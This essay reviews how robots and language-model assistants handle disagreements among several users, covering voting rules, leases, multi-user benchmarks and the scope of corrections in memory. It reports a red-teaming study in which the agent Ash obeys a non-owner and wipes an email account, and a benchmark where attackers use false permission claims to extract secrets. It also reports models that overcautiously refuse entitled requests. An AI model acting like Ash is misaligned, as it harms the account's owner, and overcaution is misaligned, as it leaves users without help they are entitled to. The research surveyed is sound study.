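Each worker earned five cents if the crowd completed the task, plus up to ten more depending on the time taken and the worker's agreement with the crowd. In early experiments, Legion displayed the action the crowd had chosen. Workers quickly learned to copy it, and the quality of their input fell. Copying raises a worker's weight without adding information about where the robot should go.

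The researchers then showed workers only whether the last command had come from them or from the crowd. This left workers unable to tell whether their input mattered. Several emailed to say that they had followed the instructions but the interface was not responding. Lasecki and colleagues suspected that workers who felt ignored gave up sooner.

In the design by Donath and colleagues, the bonus for backing the winning goal creates a similar incentive to follow the crowd. Some copying is useful there because they wanted quick decisions. Copying does more damage when the vote is supposed to combine what people have noticed independently.

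Legion also has a "co-pilot" mode that makes imitation useful. The computer's owner gets such a high weight that they always lead while at the keyboard, and the crowd takes over when they leave. Workers can raise their agreement scores by imitating the owner, so the owner can teach them by example. This arrangement makes sense when the machine has one principal and everyone else is there to help. Among several principals of equal standing, the same scoring would give the smaller group an incentive to adopt the larger group's habits.

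### Quick reactions or a consistent plan

A later experiment was less favourable to leaders. In Salisbury's doctoral thesis, *Crowd Robotics* (2018), paid crowds used four arrow keys to fly a simulated drone through two courses. One was a figure of eight made of thirteen rings, and the other was a corridor where walls suddenly appeared in front of the drone. Each rule had ten runs on each course.

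Under the leader rule, the drone received no command for 12.5 seconds of every minute, because it had to wait for one person. In one run, the leader did not react when a new wall appeared. The other workers did, but the drone changed course only after their disagreement led to a new leader.

Salisbury also tested a majority vote that updates after every input instead of at the end of each epoch. It kept the drone about 10 cm closer to the ideal path than the leader rule did. The mob rule did even better, by about 15 cm, because someone corrected each error immediately. However, a single hostile worker could take over a mob-controlled drone by pressing keys rapidly. Salisbury detected no malicious workers, so the experiment did not test how well any rule resists them.

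The fastest rule was a version of the *Borda count*, an election method in which voters rank the options and each rank earns points. People can't rank options while flying a drone, so the software infers a ranking from each key press. Pressing "forward" gives 3 points to moving forward, 2 to staying in place and 1 to moving back. The same key press also counts in a second tally that decides whether to turn, giving 2 points to not turning and 1 to each direction. With this rule, the drone flew from one ring to the next in 1.8 seconds less than under a leader, and it reacted to new walls in 1.2 seconds.

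The Borda count may not explain the result. Only the Borda version let the drone move forward and turn at the same time, which would save time on a curved course under any voting rule.

The published scoring formula also fits poorly with that explanation. Suppose three workers press "forward" and two press "left". Moving forward beats staying in place 11 to 10, but turning left loses to not turning 9 to 10. Under these scores, "forward" and "left" can both win only in an exact tie. Either ties were common among the four or so votes in each two-second window, or the software didn't follow the formula.

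The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The rings marked the drone's route, and each wall in the corridor left only one gap, so the crowd seldom had to choose between equally good plans. When a task has one obvious route and errors are easy to correct, a fast vote can work well. Leaders are more useful when successive actions have to fit together, as in a spreadsheet. Lasecki (2013), in *Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems*, still considered leader selection the most effective of Legion's rules and reported that the output stayed consistent even though the leader changed often.

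### Giving control to whoever pushes hardest

Another way to choose one person is to give control to the operator who applies the most force, as Yang, Constantinescu and Shi do in *Distributed Winner-Take-All Teleoperation of A Multi-Robot System*. In their test, three people with hand controllers competed to steer a connected team of eleven small robots. If the team obeyed everyone, opposing commands could slow it down or pull it apart.

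Their method works without a central computer. Each robot keeps a number and updates it using information from neighbouring robots and, if it has an operator, that operator's force. The number rises for robots that receive the strongest command and falls toward zero for the rest. Only robots whose number exceeds a threshold carry out their operator's command, and the others follow through their links to the team. Yang and colleagues proved that this process selects the strongest command. In practice, communication delays of up to 36 milliseconds forced them to add a damping term that the proof does not cover.

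The method keeps the team together but gives every operator a reason to push harder. Groten's results suggest that habitually forceful people would win most disputes.

### Leases and locks

Control can also go to whoever asks first, as with the *leases* in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*. When an operator opens a robot's control panel, gives it a task or starts to drive it, the software sends an *acquire* message. Repeated *heartbeat* messages keep the lease active, and a *release* message ends it. If the holder stops using the robot without releasing it, the lease becomes *stale* and someone else can take over.

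All operators have equal priority. A free robot appears white. When an operator is controlling it, it appears green to that operator and red to everyone else, who cannot give it conflicting commands. Operators can tell whether they are in control much more easily than in Legion, where workers could only guess.

The researchers had 18 pairs of people search a simulated office and hospital with three robots. In one ten-minute trial, the partners shared a room and a map and could talk. In the other, they worked in separate rooms without talking. In both trials, the leases prevented conflicting commands and the pairs found about four of the ten targets. Participants rated handovers easier when they shared a room, but found it about equally clear in both trials who controlled each robot.

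Every trial used leases, so we cannot tell from the study how much they helped. There were also more robots than people, which made it easier for people to avoid competing for the same robot.

A lease determines who may command the robot, but not what the robot should do. Ana can send the robot to the east wing and release the lease, and Ben can then acquire the lease and send the robot straight back. Because the operators have equal priority, one who knows about a danger also cannot interrupt the person in control, whereas a surgical trainer can do so by pressing a pedal.

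### When are two operators better than one?

If two people give different answers, a system could follow the more confident one. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to drive two identical-looking simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each. One robot responded after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants chose the robot they thought was more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A hundred people each completed 100 trials. The researchers excluded people who scored below 65% or gave nearly the same confidence rating every time, which left 80.

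The participants never worked together. The researchers paired their records in all 3,160 possible ways and looked at trials where both people had faced the same delays but chosen different robots. Following the more confident person gave more correct answers than always following the better performer in the pair. Following the less confident person was worse than choosing between them at random.

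The advantage shrank as the skill gap between the paired people grew. When their success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points, it was better to follow the stronger performer.

It also required at least one person with well-*calibrated* confidence, meaning they tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The study used a calibration score on which 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. When both people scored below 0.55, following the more confident one was worse than following the better performer. Pairing one of these people with someone who scored above 0.65 produced a gain. The paper also reports a gain for two well-calibrated people, but its test statistic, 1.39, is far too small for the reported significance level.

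The study's other significance levels also look too strong, because it treats the 3,160 pairs as independent although each person appears in 79 of them. More importantly, the participants had nothing to gain by overstating their confidence, whereas real colleagues would soon notice that answering "4" gets them their way. Nguyen and colleagues add that status and apparent competence could affect how real pairs decide.

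Each trial had a correct answer because one robot was more responsive. Confidence is a less useful guide when two operators prefer different routes that are equally safe, because neither is wrong.

### From an action to a lesson

One lesson from Legion for a system that learns is to choose between whole plans instead of voting on each piece separately. Suppose Ana wants the weekly report to begin with its conclusions, while Chloe wants the evidence first. If the office assistant settled each paragraph separately, it could produce a report with two sets of conclusions or none. It would do better to follow one person's structure throughout.

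Other features of these rules are less suited to a system that learns. A robot can discard the losing command because the operators will send another a second later. Legion could also record a crowd's inputs and replay them, which the researchers did with both the robot and the spreadsheet. If such a recording kept only the winning commands, a system that learned from it would treat a divided crowd as one decisive driver. To preserve the disagreement, the recording would also need to include the losing commands and who gave them.

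Some of Lasecki's later systems were meant to learn from crowds. Chorus was a chatbot whose workers proposed replies and voted on which to send. Lasecki suggested that an automated chatbot could learn from both accepted and rejected replies. Using both keeps more information than using only the accepted replies, but a rejected reply that a large minority preferred would still count as a bad example.

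Leases have a similar limit. A lease on the assistant's written memory would prevent Ana and Chloe from editing the same note at the same moment, but not from overwriting each other's edits later. If Ana sets the report length to 200 words at ten o'clock and Chloe changes it to 900 at eleven, the note will contain only Chloe's number.

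## What do current assistants do when their users disagree?

A chat assistant with three users often receives one block of text, whereas a robot with two hand controllers receives two separate signals. Software passes a language model its input as a list of messages, each with a *role*. The *system* role is for standing instructions, the *user* role is for what people type, and the *assistant* role is for the model's earlier replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format has no separate roles for separate people. When Ana, Ben and Chloe write to the same assistant, the software typically merges their messages into one user message, with a name in front of each part.

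The model processes those names as ordinary text. Unless the software guards against it, Chloe could end her message with a line that begins "Ana says" and asks for 900 words, and the line would make it look as if Ana had changed her mind. Training does little to prepare a model for several users, because the examples normally contain one user and the usual reward model learns what pleases people on average.

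### Ranks for roles

Developers publish rules about whose instructions count. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's main public document on how its general-purpose Claude models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the models, and end users. OpenAI has a similar rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a *chain of command* that includes the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five levels of authority in the Spec: root, system, developer, user and guideline.

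A ranking of roles can settle a dispute between a developer and a user. If the firm that built the office assistant caps reports at 500 words, the assistant follows that cap even though Chloe wants 900. But Ana, Ben and Chloe are all users, so their role gives the assistant no reason to prefer one of them. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about group chats, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members may all share the user role.

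A developer could write a finer ranking into the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can follow one. Each of their 853 tasks assigns ranks to individual instructions, with up to 12 ranks in one prompt. In a coding task, for example, an instruction to indent with two spaces might have rank 7 and an instruction to indent with tabs rank 3. The instruction with the lower number takes priority, so the program should use tabs. The conflicts are explicit and not designed to trick the model.

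The best of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. The scores understate how well the models resolve conflicts, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and the coding tasks average six. A model that satisfied each one 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 43% of tasks with six winning instructions ($0.87^6$).

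Other results are more worrying for anyone who wants to run an office this way. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the numbers attached to the instructions but kept their order the same, GPT-5.4's pass or fail result changed on 16.4% of the coding tasks. It should not have changed at all, though some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy also fell as prompts included more ranks and conflicts, by 24.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a lot, raising its score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort.

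### Ranks for people

Yang and colleagues attach ranks to people instead of sentences. In their benchmark, Muses-Bench, the ideal assistant chooses the permitted action with the highest weighted total of benefits to the $N$ users:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as a reply or a decision to disclose something, and $a^{*}$ is the best one. $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, given that user's private information and authority level. The weight $w_i$ sets how much user $i$ counts, and someone outside the system chooses it. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that an explicit policy permits, given the information the users have shared. The policy forbids satisfying a lower-ranked request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranked one, and it forbids revealing information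 to anyone without permission to see it.

These hard limits can reverse the result of the weighted sum. Suppose a chief executive with a weight of 10 wants to halt a project, and three senior engineers with a weight of 4 each want to continue it. If each person gains 1 from getting their way, the sum favours the engineers by 12 to 10. The policy would still halt the project, however many engineers wanted to continue it.

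Muses-Bench has three scenarios. In the first, users of different ranks send requests at the same time, and the model has to list the ones it accepts. The score for this choice, *selection F1*, compares the accepted requests $A$ with the valid ones $V$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

If a model accepts four requests, three of which are among the five it should have accepted, its score is $6/9$, or 67%. A second measure, *execution accuracy*, checks whether the model's response follows the requests that should take priority, such as a request to stay under a word limit.

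In the second scenario, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director may consult but an engineer may not. Some simulated users falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or use role-play. The *privacy* score measures how reliably the model withholds the information from people without permission, and the *utility* score measures how reliably it serves people with permission. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility.

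In the third scenario, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. Participants either state their availability at the start or reveal parts of it only when asked.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. These are the results for six of them, in percent. The last column is the average of the other five.

| Model | Selection F1 | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
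|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The averages don't show how differently the models behaved. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it also failed to give many people answers they were entitled to. GPT-5.2 was also overcautious in the first scenario, accepting fewer than half of the requests it should have. Even GLM-5.3, the best model overall, failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases.

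Privacy tended to get worse as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a single-question test would have missed most of its leaks. Execution accuracy was lower when requests conflicted than when they were compatible, dropping from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3.

### Is disagreement really the problem?

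Control experiments by Yang and colleagues cast doubt on whether conflict between users caused that fall in accuracy. They gave four models only the top-ranked person's request from each conflict case. GPT-5.2 scored 77.7, almost the same as the 77.3 it had scored with everyone present. It scored 86.4 on requests from the compatible cases, also presented alone, so the requests in the conflict cases seem to have been harder for this model to carry out even without the conflict. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did worse with a single user than with everyone present. Only the two weaker models improved, GPT-4o-mini by 5.8 points and Qwen3-30B by 11.0.

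GPT-5.6-Sol was not among the four, so its drop from 94.2 to 86.8 may have little to do with disagreement.

The evidence from scheduling meetings is much stronger. When one organiser spoke for all the participants, and the calendars and constraints stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0 to 94.4 when the organiser gave everyone's availability at the start. These models have trouble keeping track of several people even when those people don't disagree.

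The presence of other users had mixed effects on privacy. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation with several users, compared with 6.6 points when it was alone with the same attacker. GPT-5.2, by contrast, never leaked in the main test, which included several users, but leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users had kept the access policy prominent in the conversation.

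Muses-Bench tests whether a model obeys a ranking it has been given. It doesn't test whether the ranking is fair or how to aggregate the wishes of people with equal standing. Its ranks follow job titles, from 9 or 10 for top executives down to 1 for interns, but Yang and colleagues say this is a benchmark setting, not a recommendation. They warn that ranking by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. In real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy based on things like ownership and delegation, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

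That policy may put a junior person in charge. One variant of the test gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests it partly relied on its own assumptions about seniority. In the office, such a model might side with Ana because she is a director, even if the report belongs to Chloe.

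### Conflicts that go unmentioned

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues examined whether models tell users that their instructions conflict. They took 100 detailed writing requests and added demands that contradicted the original ones. One request called for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten.

Most of the commercial models could recognise such contradictions when asked whether there were any. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had an average F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o had 84.9%, where guessing would give about 49%. When the researchers only asked for the email, the models seldom brought the problem up. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, satisfying some demands and dropping others. Claude-4.5-Sonnet mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases. It asked the user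 what to do in 36% and chose a solution itself, with an explanation, in the other 9%.

Both models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may be more likely to point out a contradiction. Each contradiction also came from one person, who would probably notice a five-sentence email. Failing to mention a conflict is worse when the demands come from different people. If the assistant follows Ben's request for 250 words without saying so, Chloe may conclude that it ignored her or never received her message, and Ben won't learn that she objected.

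### Taking orders from the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues connected language models to email, a chat server, stored files and a command line. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The trouble began with someone who had no authority.

One of them, Natalie, asked Ash, an agent that belonged to a colleague named Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the whole email account. Natalie agreed and confirmed when Ash asked. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

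Asking for confirmation protects an account's owner only if the assistant asks the owner. Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account.

Shapira and colleagues found other cases of agents obeying non-owners and disclosing sensitive information, along with weaknesses that let people impersonate others. They set out to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. Their set-up was also unusually exposed, because they let untrusted people message the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software behind the agents.

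### Should the rules sit inside or outside the model?

Instead of training a model to respect users' ranks, developers can write the ranks into its prompt. Yang and colleagues gave models a verified list of users and ranks, plus a procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues also removed all lower-ranked users' requests before the model saw them. That raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but did not improve Qwen3-30B's, perhaps because some of the deleted text was useful context.

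*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses ordinary software around the model for more of the job. A program first looks up what each user may see. A planning step then decides how to handle each request, for instance by following it, following part of it or deferring it. Next, a separate call to the model writes each person's reply without access to the other users' conversations. Before a reply goes out, a second program searches it for protected text and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any that the recipient may not see.

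On the Muses-Bench privacy test, this system leaked nothing with any of four underlying models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the privacy score rose from 92.6 to 100 and the utility score from 59.7 to 98.9.

The perfect privacy score was guaranteed because the program blocks any reply that contains a string from the protected list, and the test counts a leak only when a reply contains one of those strings. A reply that describes a secret salary of $93,500 as "a little under a hundred thousand" could pass both checks.

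The higher utility score is more impressive, because a filter that only blocks replies cannot make a model more helpful. The improvement probably comes from making a separate call for each user, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that all four of their models served authorised people better when nobody else was in the conversation.

Fan and colleagues' system also improved instruction-following. In conflict cases, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 97.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 30.9% to 78.1% with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and much older model. The system had an advantage because it ran the benchmark's own checks on each draft and sent failures back for revision. But these revisions added only 3 to 6.5 points, so they explain little of GPT-4.1-nano's gain. The system makes a model call for every user in every round, which uses far more text in total. Because the calls run at the same time,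 it still finished 11% sooner than the ordinary set-up in the privacy test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Rules that someone can write down exactly are better enforced in software than left to training. A permission check could have stopped Natalie from resetting the email account, no matter how persuasive the messages were. Training alone can only make such a reset less likely, and an attacker can keep trying. But a simple check cannot determine whether Ana's "keep it brief" is compatible with Chloe's "explain the methods in full". Even in Harness-MU, a language model judges whether two requests conflict. An office assistant therefore needs a model good enough to understand the requests, as well as permissions in code, which somebody still has to assign.

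### When is it worth asking?

An assistant that notices a conflict can pick a side or consult the people involved. Asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, $c$ the cost of asking, and $q$ the chance that asking produces a clear and correct answer in time. Guessing has an expected cost of $pL$. Asking costs $c + (1-q)pL$, because the assistant has to fall back on its guess if nobody settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

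$$c < q\,p\,L$$

Suppose the weekly report is about to go to a client. The assistant's best guess is 250 words, but there is a 40% chance that the client needs the long version, and sending the wrong one would mean an hour of apologies and rewriting. Guessing therefore takes up an average of $0.4 \times 60 = 24$ minutes. Asking takes two minutes from each of three people and has a 75% chance of settling the matter. If the assistant guesses when asking fails, asking takes up an average of $6 + 0.25 \times 24 = 12$ minutes, half as much as guessing straight away.

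For an internal draft that anyone can fix in five minutes, guessing costs an average of only 2 minutes. Asking would cost 6.5.

There is also a cheaper option than stopping to ask. The assistant can write the 250-word report and tell everyone that Chloe had wanted 900. If Chloe reads the note before the report goes out, correcting a wrong guess might take 15 minutes instead of 60. With a 75% chance that she reads it in time, the expected cost is

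$$0.4 \times (0.75 \times 15 + 0.25 \times 60) = 10.5 \text{ minutes}$$

plus a few seconds of reading. This is slightly better than asking, and far better than the silence that He and colleagues observed. It works only if people can still undo the action, so it would not have helped with Ash's email account.

The calculation assumes there is a right answer. That is reasonable if Chloe knows something about the client or mistyped the number, and also for scheduling meetings, where the assistant often lacks a fact. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when participants revealed some of their availability only on request. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B often settled on a time before asking for missing availability. In one conversation, it announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time was impossible.

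If Ana and Chloe know the same facts but want different reports, asking both of them will produce the same two answers as before, so $q$ in the formula is close to zero. The assistant should then ask whoever has the authority to decide, or offer to write two versions. It also has to be careful about what its question reveals. For example, asking an engineer to approve the human resources director's request for salary figures would tell the engineer about the request.

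### Who can stop it, and who can restart it?

If a person shouts "stop" at a moving robot, checking their rank first could take too long. That is a reason for the robot to obey a stop from anyone, even someone with no authority to give it other commands.

Ignoring a justified stop does far more harm than obeying a needless one. Suppose a needless stop wastes two minutes, while ignoring a justified one causes harm equivalent to 2,000 minutes. If $p$ is now the chance that the stop is justified, the expected loss is $2(1-p)$ minutes from obeying and $2000p$ minutes from ignoring it. Obeying is better whenever $p$ is above $2/2002$, or about 0.1%. Even a stranger who is nearly always wrong is right more often than that. The person who sees the danger may also be a patient, a visitor or an intern, with no rank in the system. Letting anyone issue a stop would also let an operator interrupt a colleague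 who holds the lease on a robot.

Restarting the robot wrongly may hurt someone, whereas leaving it still for too long usually only wastes time. That justifies requiring stronger evidence to restart than to stop, such as approval from a person who is responsible for the task and has heard why the robot stopped. If anyone could restart it, Ben could cancel Ana's stop before finding out what she had seen.

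One objection is that this gives everyone a veto. Chloe could halt the assistant every time it starts a short report, until her colleagues give in and accept 900 words. Each stop would delay the work by only two minutes, but the threat of endless stops would give her more influence than any vote. If three users are equals and nobody is authorised to restart the assistant, a single stop could last forever. The arithmetic above leaves this out because it treats each stop as a one-off.

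The veto is weaker if a stop only pauses the work. For low-risk work such as report writing, the pause could expire after ten minutes unless someone responsible for the task extends it. For a robot near people, an automatic restart would be too dangerous, so the system should call a supervisor at once. In both cases, the system should record who stopped it and why. If one person stops it repeatedly, a human should review the pattern, because a system that started ignoring that person might miss an important warning.

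Stopping can be unsafe. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may do harm, so its designers have to define a safe state for it to move to. Some requests that sound cautious are commands to do something drastic. When Natalie wanted to protect a secret, for example, Ash responded by wiping an email account. People without authority should be able to request only a pause that leaves everything intact.

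"Never write more than 250 words" is a standing rule, not a pause, even if Ben phrases it as "stop writing long reports". It would also apply to Ana and Chloe next week, so the assistant should not accept it from Ben merely because he is allowed to interrupt today's draft.

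## Should one person's correction change the system for everyone?

Ben told the assistant never to write more than 250 words, but he didn't say how widely the rule should apply. His instruction could apply to only this week's draft, every report the assistant writes for him, every report it writes for the team, or every customer of the firm that sells the assistant.

Applying each correction only to the person who made it resolves much of the office dispute. If each person reads their own copy, the assistant can write 200 words for Ana, 250 for Ben and 900 for Chloe. But the dispute remains if all three sign one report and send it to a client.

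### How one person's habit becomes everyone's rule

An assistant with a shared memory can wrongly apply one person's correction to other people, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens once the memory contains one person's habit. In one test, a user thanks a workplace chat assistant for ending a summary with an "action item" and asks it to always include one. A different user later asks for a plain summary and gets an action item too. In another test, a user counting hospital patients explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant then uses that definition for someone who meant the calendar year and gives them the wrong count.

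The researchers wrote 34 conventions like these, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired each one with up to three later tasks that it could spoil. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could do all of these tasks correctly without the convention in its memory. With it, 57% to 71% of the later runs went wrong, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers chose tasks that the conventions could spoil, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary office would have the problem. The problem can also be hard to spot. On one of the two hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so the later user would usually have had no sign of trouble.

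Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each interaction before storing it, keeping the reusable content and dropping personal preferences and local definitions. In the chat workspace, the failure rate fell from 57% to 6%. It fell less on the hospital databases, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The hospital assistant also stores the code that answered each question and copies from it later. For example, the rewriting removed a rounding rule from the description but left it in the code.

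Rewriting the shared memory would also delete the first user's preference, Chloe's 900, and her next report would be short again unless the assistant kept the number somewhere else.

### The case for keeping corrections personal

The simplest remedy is to apply each correction only to the person who gave it. Then nobody has to judge whose preference counts for more. If Chloe typed 900 when she meant 300, only she gets the long report, and she is well placed to notice the mistake. She also has no reason to exaggerate, because if she wants 600 words and asks for 900, she will get 900.

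Personal scope can be cheap as well. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, leave a shared model frozen and keep a small separate record, or *state*, for each user. The model scores a list of options and picks one, and the user either accepts it or names a replacement. The state counts what the user has chosen before. It also contains two short lists of numbers that adjust the model's scores. After each response, each list $\mu$ changes according to

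$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \tau_t d_t, \qquad \tau_t = \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{\max(0,\ \gamma - m_t)}{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the difference between the features of the option the user wanted and those of the option it is compared with. The number $m_t$ is the wanted option's current lead in score, $\gamma$ is the lead it should have, and $C$ limits the size of a step. Feng and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $C$ to 1.

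Suppose the model scores a 250-word report 0.5 above a 900-word one, and Chloe replaces the first with the second. The 900-word report's lead is $-0.5$. If $\lVert d_t\rVert^2$ is 2, the step is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. The next time the same choice comes up, the 900-word report leads by $-0.5 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1$. If it had already led by 1 before Chloe's correction, the list would not have changed.

In the main test, the system predicted which of 15 tags a person would give a film, across 711 decisions by 92 people. The frozen model was right 39.4% of the time and the version with personal state 44.8%. On decisions made after at least two rounds of feedback, the figures were 41.6% and 56.1%. Each user's state took up at most 324 bytes, and wiping it restores the original model for that user. The method suits choices that recur, but in a news test where the articles kept changing, a rival method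 that summarises each user as a learned list of numbers did better overall.

### Where personal scope runs out

When people have to share one report, the assistant can sometimes divide it into parts that suit different readers. A 200-word summary followed by 700 words of methods lets Ana stop after the summary and gives Chloe the detail she wants. A robot carrying one tray can't divide its task this way.

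Even a private report can affect other people. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to leave failed safety tests out of the reports it writes for her, and she uses those reports to decide whether a product ships. Her correction changes only her own reports, but it puts customers at risk, and they have no chance to correct the assistant.

Personal scope is also a poor fit for factual corrections. If Chloe corrects the spelling of the client's name, Ana and Ben shouldn't have to do it again. *Learning on the Job* gives some idea of how much sharing can help. Its agents handled 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and saved a rule to memory in the form "when this happens, do that". Average success rose from 6.4% to 17.0% for Mistral Large and from 24.8% to 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers swapped the finished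 memories, Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's memory and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's, both better than with no memory.

These were ideal conditions for sharing corrections, because every correction was true and a bank's rules don't depend on who is asking. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, which built the memory system they tested. The results support sharing checked facts, but not applying Chloe's taste to Ana's reports.

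Safety rules need a wide scope for a different reason. If Ben discovers that the assistant has been sending drafts to the wrong client, the fix should cover everyone's drafts, not just his. He also shouldn't be able to switch off, for himself, a check that protects the client. A sensible default is to apply an urgent safety fix to everyone immediately, have a responsible person review it soon afterwards, and require approval before anyone loosens a protection.

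### How far should a correction spread?

The assistant can start with a narrow scope and widen it when the evidence justifies that. Let $p$ be the chance that a correction also suits another user, $r$ the cost to that user of having to repeat it, and $w$ the cost of applying it to them wrongly. Extending the correction is worthwhile when $(1-p)w < pr$, which means

$$p > \frac{w}{w+r}$$

If repeating a correction takes 2 minutes and an unnoticed wrong rule wastes 30, the assistant should be at least 94% sure that a correction suits other people before extending it to them. The client's name would meet that threshold, but Chloe's 900 would not, because Ana and Ben have already asked for something else. Telling people where a rule came from makes it safer to share. If a note such as "Chloe asked for this format" reduces the time lost to a wrong rule to 3 minutes, the threshold drops to 60%.

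A system can't decide from permissions alone whether one person's correction should apply to everyone. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that access control determines who can read or write a memory, but not which memories should become shared, lasting and able to shape behaviour.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues let requirements change the model's default behaviour but apply refinements only in suitable cases. A request counts as a requirement only if every fully valid answer must include it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, classed 19% of the pieces of feedback from real conversations as requirements, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable, so most of the feedback was no basis for changing the default.

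Keeping requirements and refinements apart also improved results. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.8 to 53.2, while training both into the same default behaviour raised it to only 51.1. The part of the system that applies refinements needed examples of when to leave an answer unchanged. Without them, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%. Gains from real feedback were smaller. On new requests from the same source as the real conversations, the share of answers that an automatic judge preferred to the originals rose by only about one percentage point.

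"Write the weekly report" doesn't imply any particular length, so this test would class 200, 250 and 900 words all as refinements. The component that applies refinements sees the task and the draft but not who will read it. Unless the software adds the reader's name to the task, that component can't learn that only Chloe should get 900 words.

### Where to keep a correction

A state like the one Feng and colleagues use cannot carry Chloe's preference over to Ana, because the system never loads Chloe's state when working for Ana. A shared memory needs rules to keep their preferences separate. The 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* found that current frameworks for teams of agents tend either to share everything or to give each agent a sealed store.

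*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course by keeping both a private store and a shared one. It represents permissions as a network of users, agents and resources whose links can change over time. *AIM* (2026) enforces ownership in the search index itself, so a search on Ana's behalf cannot return Chloe's private notes, regardless of how the language model evaluates the request.

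Permission to use a memory can also be separate from permission to change it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces with three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit the task's specifications, and viewers can load the workspace and extend it with their own data but not change the original. If Ana owned the report template and Chloe were a viewer, Chloe could work from the template but not change Ana's version.

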